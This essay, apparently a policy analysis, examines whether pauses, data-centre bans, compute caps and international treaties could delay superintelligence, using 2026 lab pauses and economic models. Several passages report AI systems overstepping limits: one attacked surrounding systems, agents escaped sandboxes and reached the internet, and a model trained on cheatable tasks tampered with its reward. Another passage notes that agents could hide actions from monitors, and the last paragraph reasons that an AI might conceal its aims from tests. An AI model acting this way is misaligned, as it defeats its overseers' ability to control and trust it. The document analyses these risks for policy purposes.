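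OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face attack, giving a model very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to attack those systems in 56 percent of tests when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never did. But a two-week pause probably explains little of the difference, since OpenAI calls Astra's behaviour the culmination of several long-running projects, some of which changed the earliest stage of training. A model might also learn to avoid a trap modelled on a famous incident without becoming more trustworthy elsewhere. By the end of September, OpenAI had a successor to Astra that was worse at staying within its permissions, so whatever the company had learned did not automatically carry over to the next model.

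In September OpenAI used teams of AI agents to attack its own defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software that the company relied on, escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data, so the exercise also helped people outside the company. OpenAI fixed what the agents had found and barred its research models from the internet before it resumed training. It did a lot in 11 days, but the number of problems found is worrying because the company had spent much of the summer strengthening these systems.

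Outsiders have only partly checked the work. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported on 22 October that a trial review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the repairs. The condition for restarting was that OpenAI itself was confident in its safeguards.

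Anthropic's emergency pause followed much the same course. The company built a classifier, a program that detects when a model probes the limits of its environment or unexpectedly has internet access, and installed it before most of the suspended training resumed. A few high-risk tasks stayed suspended until staff could review them by hand. Anthropic also stopped outside groups from testing the hacking skills of its unreleased models until those groups adopted stricter rules, such as checking before each test that the sandbox is sealed.

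The April freeze was a different kind of pause because Anthropic chose it before any public alarm. The company had been producing training tasks faster than it could check them. Some tasks rewarded cheating, and others were impossible to solve honestly. For about a month, nobody could change the tasks in use except to test and fix them, while engineers rebuilt the system that managed them. The company flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks as faulty and reinstated them only after repairs. In a related effort, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work. Most teams had met them by early summer.

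Anthropic later tested whether such repairs matter by deliberately training a model on 80 real tasks that were open to cheating. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several of the company's public models misbehaved as much. So a month spent cleaning up training tasks may well have prevented worse behaviour. But it did not prevent the incidents Anthropic reported in July, which happened in test environments run by an outside company. Human reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings about faulty tasks as false alarms.

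The April freeze is the closest episode in the table to a prepared pause, because the company decided in advance what to repair and what the repairs had to achieve. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, similarly argued that slowing down should mean taking as long as needed to meet reasonable safety standards. The same article reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems and several other senior safety staff had recently left. A pause of a given length is less useful if the people who know the problem best are gone.

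Nearly all this work dealt with faults that engineers could identify and repair in weeks. Better sandboxes and monitors usefully reduce the state hazard of existing systems. They do much less to reduce the step hazard of a superintelligence, which might find flaws that no weaker attacker had found. OpenAI concedes that its monitoring cannot replace good alignment as models become more capable.

### Data-centre bans

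A frightened public is more likely to demand limits on data centres than a pause in reinforcement learning, which few voters have heard of. Data centres are large, visible and often unpopular with their neighbours, and a local authority can refuse one without defining artificial intelligence. In August 2026 Texas paused grid approvals for data centres. Whatever the motive, such a pause uses powers that officials already have, so an alarmed government could impose one within days.

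In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies wrote a letter asking the US government to help develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reviewed the letter. It is unsure how large the dangers are, but thinks that if they begin to appear, politicians under pressure may reach for crude measures, such as a recently proposed ban on AI data centres. It argues that such a ban would slow AI research but would also prevent people from using new computing power to solve other problems. The institute is not neutral, since it wants Congress to make data centres easier to build, but its objection doesn't depend on that preference.

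A halt to new grid connections leaves existing data centres running. Axios reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 specialised chips (GPUs), and a ban on new construction would not have affected a site that was already operating. Owners could also replace old chips with faster ones in the same building. At first, the halt would mainly limit growth, and each company would decide which of its projects got less computing power.

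Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power and uses 40 for research and 60 to serve customers. It expects to have 200 units next year, split in the same proportions, but a ban holds it at 100. It can still give researchers all 80 units planned for them that year if it leaves customers only 20, a sixth of the 120 planned for them. In practice the company would probably divide the shortfall more evenly, because customers' payments help to fund the research. But a company that believes it is in a race has a strong reason to protect research first.

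That protection would end if the ban lasted, because the same company would want 160 units for research the following year and has only 100 in total. A long national ban could therefore slow frontier work considerably, as the Institute for Progress says it would. If voters or courts reversed the ban within a year, the main effects might be slower chatbots and higher prices.

A regional ban would have even less effect, because companies can build elsewhere. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and began again, selectively, in 2022. During the pause, developers built heavily in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait. Developers turned away from Texas could likewise build in another state.

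The institute's alternative is to decide beforehand which kinds of automated AI research would be too risky and, once a company crosses that threshold, to move chips and staff from that research to safety work or useful applications. Governments could not enforce this between rival countries today, because they would need to verify what a foreign data centre was computing without seeing its secrets. Fist, Khan and colleagues estimate in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that barely 50 people in the world are working on the technology for this. A government that panicked before the technology was ready would have blunter measures to choose from.

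### Support for a ban

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for severe restrictions on AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. It found that 64 percent wanted nobody to develop superhuman AI, either ever or until developers could show it to be safe and controllable. Respondents did not have to weigh that answer against higher prices or a lost job, so support for an actual ban could be much weaker. Support could also grow quickly after a disaster.

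Political support for a slowdown was weak in Washington in autumn 2026, even though the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for one. President Trump agreed with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers, but told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to the Los Angeles Times. State officials were more willing to act. Florida's attorney general, who had sued OpenAI in June, asked a court for a temporary order to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks, Asianet Newsable reports. If granted, the order would restrict what OpenAI could release but would not stop it from continuing to train models.

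### Whether the frontier slowed

The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many tests into one score for each model. In September 2026, Epoch estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a gain of 17 points in 13 months, slightly faster than that trend. The index therefore shows no sign of a slowdown after the summer pauses.

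It would be surprising if the September pause had a visible effect on Epoch's scores. At 14 points a year, a complete worldwide halt to progress would lower scores by about half a point if it lasted two weeks, and by about 0.4 points if it lasted 11 days. Epoch's score for o1, an OpenAI model from December 2024, differs by 0.4 points between two editions of its own table. A routine revision could therefore hide an effect as large as that of the whole September pause.

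Timing makes the effect even harder to find. A model's score appears when the company releases the model, often long after most of its training. The largest run that OpenAI held back until 28 August was for future versions of Astra, so delaying it could not have lowered Astra's own score. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 at the start of September, while some of the company's training was still on hold. The commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems* guesses that the model had finished training well before its release and had spent the intervening weeks in safety checks.

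Progress also depends on new chips, better methods and how much of the research AI systems can do themselves, all of which were changing during the same months. To isolate the effect of a pause, researchers would need to know what the company would have released without it. They would learn more from internal records of each run's planned and actual start dates than from any public index.

The new safeguards could slow OpenAI for longer than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Nobody has published an estimate of how much this slows research overall. But the August pause lasted two weeks, or about 4 percent of a year, so safeguards that slowed research by 4 percent would delay the company by about that much every year.

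Repeated pauses could also add up. OpenAI paused some of its most important training twice, for a total of 25 days, in the roughly ten weeks between late July and the start of October, and it expects to pause again as new problems emerge. At that rate, it would lose about four months of this training a year. However, two pauses are a poor basis for a forecast, and other research continued during both. Even a slowdown of that size at one company might not show in the index's best score, which would keep rising if a rival released a better model.

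## How long a ban would hold back superintelligence

A government in a hurry would probably limit training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic such as one multiplication. How long a fixed limit remains useful depends on how quickly algorithms improve.

### How soon better methods defeat a cap

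Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from about threefold to sixtyfold a year. The low figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who found that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell by about two thirds each year. Their study covered models from 2012 to 2023 and focused mainly on pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a similar estimate from Epoch AI, that the compute needed halves roughly every eight months.

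*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found much faster progress among models from 2023 to 2025. It also counts post-training, the later stages that teach a model to reason or follow instructions. For each level of ability, the researcher took the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, and fitted a line to estimate how fast the compute needed was falling. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the researcher's own judgement was 60-fold.

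Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an intermediate guess of tenfold a year, including post-training, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold.

To see what these rates mean for a ban, suppose that with today's methods a dangerous system would need 1,000 times the capped compute. At threefold progress it would need 333 times the cap after one year and 111 times after two. The cap stops working once the yearly gains multiply to 1,000:

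years the cap lasts = log 1,000 ÷ log (yearly gain)

| Yearly gain | Source of the figure | Years the cap lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, pre-training | 6.3 |
| 6-fold | A value in between, for illustration | 3.9 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI author's best guess | 3.0 |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 2.5 |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 1.7 |

The MIRI researcher expected about 20-fold progress over the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. The cap could last ten years if progress continued at the low end of that range, but only 16 months at the high end.

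The figure of 1,000 is invented. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody knows how large a training run would need to be to produce a particularly dangerous system. If the true gap were only tenfold, every time in the table would shrink by two thirds. A regulator could respond by lowering the cap, but would have to cut it by two thirds every year at the slowest rate and by more than 98 percent every year at the fastest. The cap would soon cover work that universities and small companies do routinely.

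### Why progress might slow under a ban

All these rates come from years when researchers could publish, recruit and experiment freely. A ban that also restricted research should last longer. If it halved the pace on the formula's logarithmic scale, from a threefold yearly gain to about 1.7-fold, the cap would last 12.6 years instead of 6.3.

The fastest estimates also include gains that a worldwide ban would partly prevent. MIRI's figures measure how little compute a later developer needs to match a score that somebody has already reached. One method is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of an earlier model's ability with about 3 percent of its training compute. Under a worldwide cap, nobody could legally build a new, larger model to copy from. The 60-fold rate is therefore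 more relevant to a rival chasing a leader than to a world in which everyone has stopped.

Some improvements also work better in larger training runs. Epoch AI describes an experiment that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. At 10^15 FLOP the Transformer needed about a sixth of the older design's compute to do as well, and at 3 × 10^16 FLOP only a twenty-sixth. If most progress is like this, freezing the size of training runs would also remove much of the benefit of better methods.

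But that evidence is thin. The researchers extrapolated to modern models from experiments about 100,000 times smaller. The Epoch AI author also points out that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. Developers could keep collecting and cleaning data under a cap.

Even if frontier training stopped completely, some research would continue. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that publishes detailed forecasts of AI development, considers a rule that companies must use all their compute to serve customers. It expects two main kinds of work to continue under this rule. Companies might stockpile training data for later use, and their engineers would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently.

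### Chips that pile up during a ban

A model by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, can be used to estimate how much time would be lost to overhang. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies a late stage of AI development, from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field, which is somewhat short of superintelligence. Gan assumes that this stage takes 18 months at full speed, that a laboratory's compute doubles every six months, and that quadrupling the compute used for research doubles the pace of research.

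Now suppose every developer stops at the start of this period and waits for two years. Nobody makes any progress, but factories keep delivering chips. Compute doubles four times, to 16 times its original level, so research restarts at four times its old speed. Work that would have taken 18 months now takes 6.5. (It does not fall to 4.5 because the chips would also have multiplied during the original 18 months.) The end point arrives 30.5 months after the ban began instead of 18, so the two-year ban delays it by 12.5 months.

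The table shows the results of this calculation, rounded to the nearest month, for other pauses. It also shows what would happen if the ban slowed or stopped the growth in chips. In every case, growth returns to its old rate when the ban ends.

| Length of pause | Chips double every 6 months | Chips double every year | No new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 months gained | 8 months | 12 months |
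| 2 years | 13 months | 17 months | 24 months |
| 3 years | 22 months | 27 months | 36 months |
| 5 years | 43 months | 47 months | 60 months |

Overhang cancels a larger share of a short ban than of a long one. In the first column, it cancels more than half of a one-year pause but less than a third of a five-year pause, because extra chips can never save more than the 18 months of work that remained when the pause began. If superintelligence were further away, developers would have more time to use their accumulated chips, and a long pause could lose more.

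The usual reply is that a credible ban would also cut investment in chips. Companies buy them partly to train better models, and few would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on hardware they could not use for that. Lower investment would move the outcome towards the right of the table. Gan lists the fixed growth of compute among the paper's limitations.

How far investment fell would depend on what the ban allowed and how long investors expected it to last. Under a ban on training alone, companies could still earn money by running existing models for customers, so they would have reason to keep buying chips. A panic-driven ban might reduce orders even less if investors expected the next government to repeal it, because a company that kept buying chips would be well placed when the ban ended.

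The AI Futures Project compares unused chips to "dry tinder" that could fuel very fast AI progress after an international agreement collapsed. It therefore proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", under which neither country could count on keeping its stockpile if the deal broke down.

### When only one country stops

The example so far assumes that everybody obeys, but if only the United States stopped, Chinese developers could carry on. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, think the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American pause. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months but thinks China would need about a year to close it. It argues that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using methods that Americans discovered, and that a halt in the United States would cut off the supply of both.

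Gan's model shows how this could turn a six-month lead into 12 months. The follower advances in two ways, through its own research and by copying the leader. Its own research closes a steady amount of the gap each month. Copying closes a fixed share of whatever gap is left, so it contributes less and less as the follower catches up:

speed of catching up = own research + copying rate × remaining gap

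If the gap is 100 points and the follower was keeping pace until the leader stopped, then, ignoring growth in compute, the follower at first closes 16.7 points a month, about 13.3 by copying and 3.4 through its own research. When 50 points remain, copying closes only 6.6 points a month and the total has dropped to 10. When 10 points remain, the follower closes fewer than 5 a month, mostly through its own research. The first half of the gap takes less than four months to close, and the second half takes more than eight.

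However, Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and then calculated how much copying they implied, so agreement between the two sources adds no support to the 12-month estimate. In the full version of the model, copying accounts for 81 percent of the follower's initial progress, a share nobody has measured. In the simpler version, a lead of four months would put the share at 94 percent, and a lead of eight months would put it at 58 percent.

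Twelve months is also only the time the leader can wait before losing first place. The ban could delay superintelligence for longer, because a follower that has caught up has nobody left to copy. In Gan's model, the follower's own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's pace at the same level. By the same equations, if the leader never restarted, the follower would reach the end point about 48 months after the halt, 30 months later than without a halt.

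That is probably too optimistic. It assumes that the follower would not do more of its own research once copying stopped working, and that nobody else was close behind. A country that had just taken the lead might spend much more, and could hire researchers who had lost their jobs because of the ban. It would also decide how carefully to build the system, which may matter as much as when the system is built.

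A leader that slows down is more likely to keep its lead than one that stops. Gan finds that the leader can stay ahead indefinitely if it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. Under the paper's assumptions, this takes less than 1 percent of the leader's compute, compared with the 50 percent it uses at full speed. But at that minimum pace, the lead eventually shrinks to almost nothing, which leaves no time to respond to a surprise.

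Better security would lengthen the time a rival needs to catch up. If the leader halved the rate at which its rival could copy its work, the catch-up time would rise from 12 months to 14.9. Halving the growth of the rival's research capacity, which is roughly what limits on chip exports aim to do, would raise it only to 13.3 months. A government could therefore sustain a longer halt if it combined a ban with protection against theft, but that protection takes time to build.

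### When rivals stop together

If the United States and China both stopped, neither would pull ahead, but each would need to know that the other had really stopped. If the follower restarted in secret, the leader would have to discover this and resume its own work before the follower caught up. At the start of a joint pause, the leader would have 12 months to do so. The follower's extra chips would cut this to 8.6 months after a year of pausing and 5.7 months after two. Gan calls this window the agreement's "clock", and it shrinks even though the visible gap in capability stays the same.

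Gan then asks whether the two governments would choose to keep such an agreement. Each outcome has a value for each country. Keeping the agreement is worth 2.5, an open race 1.0, and cheating successfully 3.2. A cheat whom inspectors catch in time gets only the value of the open race, because the other side restarts. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection in time reaches about 32 percent:

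0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 ≈ 2.5

Inspectors with 12 months to reach 32 percent can work fairly slowly. With only six months, they must make discoveries at twice the rate, which costs twice as much. Neither country will spend more on inspection than it gains by avoiding the race, which is 1.5 in this example. At the cost Gan assumes, that covers inspection only if the window is at least 6.9 months. The window shrinks to that length 18.9 months into the pause, after which inspection costs more than the agreement is worth to either country.

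Several changes would move the date.

| Change to the example | Last month in which both would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspection costs twice as much | Never begins |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and does not rely on copying | Never begins |

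Matched safety research helps because it makes the joint pause less dangerous. Each country then has more to lose by breaking the agreement and is willing to give up more to protect it. In the example, which assumes a 36-month pause, the agreement does not break down at month 31.8 because too little time remains for a secret project to catch up before both sides restart.

The dates give only the nominal delay, which is how long the agreement holds. If compute keeps doubling every six months, the overhang calculation gives effective delays of about 9, 14 and 18 months for pauses of 18.9, 25.5 and 31.8 months.

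Gan acknowledges how much these results depend on chosen numbers. The model calculates how fast the follower's window shrinks from assumed values for compute growth and the initial lag. The values of the four possible outcomes and the cost of inspection are illustrative, and Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control. The model also fixes the leader's own window for cheating at 12 months. If extra chips shortened that window too, and 12 months of full-speed progress were enough for a decisive advantage, cooperation would end at month 12.4.

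The size of the danger matters even more. The example uses milder risks than the rest of the paper, where a race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. With risks that high, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather stay paused than join the race, so the rival would not believe its threat to restart. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, and cooperation becomes possible from month 6.1, but only until month 10.4. In a lower-risk version, governments have less reason to cooperate, and the agreement fails almost immediately. The basic mechanism is plausible, but month 18.9 should not be taken as a forecast.

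In the model, a rival that cheats achieves decisive success once it catches up with the paused leader. But even if the leader waited out the full 36 months while the rival advanced, the leader would still reach the end point first, at month 39.6, because its research is so much faster. Cheating is therefore tempting only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example in a military confrontation.

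### A five-year pause and a halt without an end date

Two detailed proposals aim for much longer delays than Gan's example. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation rather than a prediction, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Gan's summary, the two countries reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only at audited sites.

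Slower AI development before the pause therefore accounts for half of the ten years. Co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios' *First look* that development would be spread over "many, many years, maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. The pause lasts 60 months, more than three times as long as cooperation holds in Gan's main example.

Gan's pause and Plan A are not directly comparable, because Gan's pause begins when AI can automate coding, well before the level at which Plan A stops. Plan A also limits growth to one doubling a year by capping compute and letting countries trade their allowances, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project. Gan's window shrinks because compute grows, so a limit on chips would help the agreement last. If the number of chips stopped growing altogether, the window would stay at its original length.

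Under Plan A, governments could extend the pause if alignment remained unsolved in 2040. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, objects that it describes how governments would monitor compute but contains no procedures for making decisions. That could be a serious weakness in 2040, because one country might believe its systems were safe while the other wanted to wait, and without an agreed way to settle the matter, the pause could end by default.

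MIRI's proposed treaty has no fixed end date. It is meant to prevent superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which MIRI thinks could take decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and would have to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The upper limit would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about four times as much compute to train.

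The coalition would find existing chips through purchase records, electricity use, whistleblowers and intelligence work, and would track new ones from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common AI chip, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performed roughly 400 trillion useful operations a second, they would need about five years to complete a prohibited training run, though better methods would reduce the computation a secret project needed.

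This is why the treaty would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or could make the rules impossible to check, as governments already do for some work on nuclear and chemical weapons. For a cap to hold for 20 years against a system that now needs 1,000 times the compute it allows, yearly progress would have to stay below about 1.4-fold. For 30 years, the limit is about 1.26-fold. The lowest estimate in the first table is far above both figures.

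Plan A does nearly the opposite, requiring developers to publish their AI research. The AI Futures Project argues that openness makes inspection easier and discourages companies from looking for new methods, since competitors would immediately share the benefit. That may work well if most improvements require huge amounts of compute, because inspectors could still control who used them. But if somebody discovered a method that worked on modest hardware, publishing it would let thousands of groups use it, and limits on data centres would no longer provide much protection. MIRI's approach is safer in that case, but it is much harder to enforce, because inspectors can't detect an idea by its size or electricity use, as they can a data centre.

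Scher and colleagues also argue that a halt must eventually cover every country. They estimate that an agreement between the United States and China without worldwide enforcement would last only until the next developer caught up, probably in a couple of years. They expect the two countries to persuade or pressure almost every other country to join. They believe their treaty would work technically if governments adopted it today, but say that advances in AI could make it less effective and that the political will does not yet exist.

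A panic-driven ban would have to begin without most of the laws, institutions and technical tools needed to enforce it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI, recommends building these in advance as an "off switch" that would let governments stop AI development when they decided to. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could order its own companies to pause with almost no preparation. An international pause is harder because, without a trusted way to tell permitted uses of chips from forbidden ones, each country might have to shut down the large majority of its GPUs, including those that serve ordinary customers. Governments would then be under pressure to switch them back on within weeks, long before inspectors were ready to enforce narrower restrictions.

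## Whether a short delay helps if alignment remains unsolved

Suppose a hurried ban overcame all these obstacles and held superintelligence back by three years everywhere in the world. Many people who fear AI would still expect little from it. They argue as follows:

1. The ban will end within a few years.
2. Nobody will have solved alignment by then.
3. Building a superintelligence without a solution is almost certainly fatal.
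4. The ban therefore changes the date of the catastrophe but not the outcome.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the three premises, because it also requires somebody to build a superintelligence soon after the ban ends, while alignment is still unsolved. Sceptics usually assume this will happen because they expect companies and governments to compete as before. But if the ban left behind stricter laws or a more cautious public, the conclusion could be false even if all three premises were true.

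### Yudkowsky's objection to a six-month pause

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants a much stricter ban, made one of the strongest statements of the argument in TIME in March 2023, when he explained why he had not signed the Future of Life Institute's letter. He thought the six-month pause it proposed would be "better than no moratorium" but far too short. AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its abilities at that time. He thought that making a superhuman system safe, even in the minimal sense that it does not kill everyone, could easily take half as long, or about 30 years, which is 60 times the length of the proposed pause.

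This is a loose analogy between two kinds of research, and the history of one is weak evidence of how long the other will take. Yudkowsky's point about mistakes is stronger. Engineers normally learn from failures, but if a superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from it, so researchers would have to succeed on the first attempt that mattered. He said he would support a six-month pause if anyone had a plan that could be completed in that time, but that nobody had one. He instead demanded an indefinite worldwide shutdown with no exception for militaries.

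Yudkowsky expects everyone to die if somebody builds a superintelligence under conditions like those of 2023, but he thinks people could in principle survive one with careful preparation and new scientific insights. So he agrees that delay is valuable if it is long enough.

### Why alignment might need decades of serial work

More money and staff can speed up some research, but not work in which each step depends on the one before. Nate Soares illustrates this with invented figures in *A note about differential technological development*. Suppose alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can do 900 of those in separate five-year projects, so a large enough workforce could finish them in five years. The other 100 belong to four problems that each take 25 years of serial work. Different people can work on the four problems at once, but adding more people can't finish any of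 them in less than 25 years.

Soares thinks many people can share the work of studying how an AI system behaves, but that finding the right concepts for understanding minds and goals is harder to share. He argues that a field often builds on slightly mistaken ideas until a new generation, trained in its methods but less attached to those ideas, finds a better approach. If alignment needs three such rounds, he doubts that any number of researchers could complete them in five years. Others who take this argument seriously suggest that alignment may need a pause of 10 to 30 years, though some are not confident that it will.

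In Soares's example, researchers need 25 years to solve alignment. If AGI is 24 years away, a two-year delay gives them enough time and turns certain failure into success. If AGI is only five years away, a three-year delay still leaves them 17 years short.

Sceptics tend to think little time remains. MIRI wrote in *The Problem* (2025) that it would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it took two decades. Even if it took 20 years, a three-year ban would give Soares's researchers only 23 years, two fewer than they need.

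### What three extra years are worth

If alignment will probably still be unsolved when a ban ends, the ban will probably only delay the outcome. It can still have value, because nobody can be certain that alignment will remain unsolved.

Suppose a superintelligence has a 95 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if alignment is unsolved and a 5 percent chance if it is solved. A solution then removes 90 points of risk. Suppose also that researchers are equally likely to find the solution in any year, however long they have already searched, and that superintelligence would arrive immediately without the ban. Then:

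chance of a solution = 1 − e^(−years of delay ÷ average wait in years)

fall in risk = 90 points × chance of a solution

Here e is a mathematical constant, about 2.718. The table shows the value of three years of effective delay.

| How long a solution takes | Chance of finding it in three years | Risk after the delay | Fall in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years on average | 6% | 90% | 5 points |
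| 10 years on average | 26% | 72% | 23 points |
| Certainly at least 30 years | 0% | 95% | None |

A partial solution is worth nothing in this example, but a short delay still has value because each year brings some chance of a complete solution. The delay is worthless only to someone who is certain that a solution will take longer than the delay allows. A person who was 80 percent sure that alignment needs at least 30 years, but otherwise expected an average wait of ten years, would value the three-year delay at nearly 5 points.

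These figures are high estimates of a ban's benefit. If overhang and secret work reduced the effective delay to one year, risk would fall by about 2 percentage points with an average wait of 50 years for a solution, and by about 9 with an average wait of ten. The benefit also shrinks if superintelligence is further away, because researchers might solve the problem without a ban. If superintelligence is five years away and the average wait is ten years, they have a 39 percent chance of solving it in time without a ban. Three extra years would then lower the risk by 14 points instead of 23.

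The assumption that each year is equally promising matters even more. Suppose two problems each take 20 years to solve on average. One needs a single insight that could come at any time, so researchers have a 14 percent chance of finding it in three years. The other needs ten insights in a fixed order, each taking two years on average, and the chance of finding all ten in three years is about four in a million. But if researchers already had nine of the ten, they would have a 78 percent chance of finding the last one in three years. A three-year ban could therefore be almost useless early in the research and very valuable near the end. Nobody knows how many insights alignment needs or how many researchers already have.

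*The benefit of intervening sooner*, a blog post, uses a similar sequence of ten stages to estimate how much an earlier start on alignment helps. It considers a plan to make people more intelligent and then have them work on the problem. The enhanced researchers have no chance of success for 20 years, and then need to complete ten stages that take about two years each. Each year, if AGI has not already arrived and caused ruin, there is a 5 percent chance that it will. Starting the plan in five years instead of ten lowers the chance of ruin by 2.3 percentage points.

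Delaying AGI by five years would have the same effect, because the outcome in this model depends only on whether the researchers finish before AGI arrives. By the same equations, a three-year delay would add about 1.3 points if the plan began in ten years. The delay still helps slightly, even though success takes more than 20 years, because AGI might be decades away. The last row of the earlier table shows no benefit because that example assumed superintelligence was due immediately.

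The post assumes that ruin is certain unless the plan succeeds. If something else might prevent ruin, the benefit would be smaller. The post also assumes that the enhanced researchers are very likely to succeed within 50 years, which could be too optimistic.

### Carlsmith's case for more time at each stage

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in his own name, rejects the assumption in all these calculations that alignment is a single problem with a single deadline. In an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he expects AI to advance through several stages, at each of which developers need enough time to make sure the systems they build next will not destroy humanity. More time can help at any stage, even if nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence.

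Carlsmith thinks it is misleading to imagine one long pause followed by the same race as before. He would prefer rules that apply at every new level of capability and let developers continue when they meet a safety standard. Regulators could adjust the standard if, for example, an unapproved project was catching up. He also objects to demanding a formal proof of safety before anyone resumes development, because other dangers continue during the pause.

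Carlsmith expects the first few years of delay to be the most valuable, since researchers could begin with the easiest improvements. A ban is also most likely to provide those years. He believes that a large coalition of countries could use controls on computing power to block the most dangerous systems for at least a few years. He is much less confident that it could block them for decades, because inspectors would struggle to stop algorithmic progress.

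A year of delay can be worthwhile even if it lowers the risk from AI only slightly. Carlsmith puts the background risk to humanity's survival at about 0.1 percent a year, and the average person's chance of dying at about 0.75 percent a year. Even if a safe superintelligence would remove both risks, he calculates that the minimum reduction in AI risk needed to justify another year of delay is between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. The lower end applies to someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term future. In the pessimistic case with an average wait of 50 years, the first year of delay lowers risk by nearly 2 points, which is above this range.

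Carlsmith's approach depends on developers recognising when the next system will be dangerous. In his TIME article, Yudkowsky warned that a laboratory could cross an important threshold without noticing. If he is right, developers could meet every standard and still build a system they can't control.

The extra time might also come at the wrong stage. A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* points out that progress may partly catch up after a temporary slowdown. Powerful AI would arrive later, but "crunch time", the critical period just before it arrives, would be shorter. If a ban added two years while AI was still too weak to teach researchers much about superintelligence, and overhang then cut six months from the final year, alignment researchers could be worse off despite a net delay of 18 months. A ban that began later, or was followed by limits on the speed of progress, would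 avoid much of this problem.

### Handing the work to an AI

OpenAI's stated plan to have a future AI do its alignment research alarmed Yudkowsky. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, thinks a version of this plan could succeed. Humans would only have to align the first AI that could take over the research, rather than a superintelligence, and that AI could then work out how to align its successors. It would need to be at least as capable as the people it replaced, have enough time to do the work well, and faithfully serve their interests on long tasks that they could not check.

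If AIs can do alignment research, the argument from serial work is much weaker. Alignment might still take humans decades to think through, but AIs could think faster and work in far greater numbers. A ban would have to last only until people could trust AIs to do this research.

Greenblatt suggests that developers deliberately train some models to misbehave and test possible remedies on them. They could also give an AI difficult questions that people have already spent years investigating, to see whether it stays honest when its work is hard to check. He thinks that if these tests were reliable, developers would probably find a combination of remedies that worked within 32 attempts. But he acknowledges that detecting misalignment consistently is a serious problem.

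He thinks there is about a 5 percent chance that alignment requires a pause of 10 to 30 years. His priorities would stay the same even if he put that chance at 50 percent, because he thinks a one-year pause is much easier to obtain than a 20-year one and guesses that a well-used year could halve a 40 percent risk.

Sceptics reply that Greenblatt assumes the hardest part of the problem is already solved. If nobody knows how to make an AI trustworthy on tasks that people can't check, nobody can align the AI that is supposed to take over the research. An AI that could do this research might also understand why it should hide its real aims. A test might reveal the deception without showing developers how to remove it, and if they kept changing the model until it passed, they might only teach it to deceive them better.

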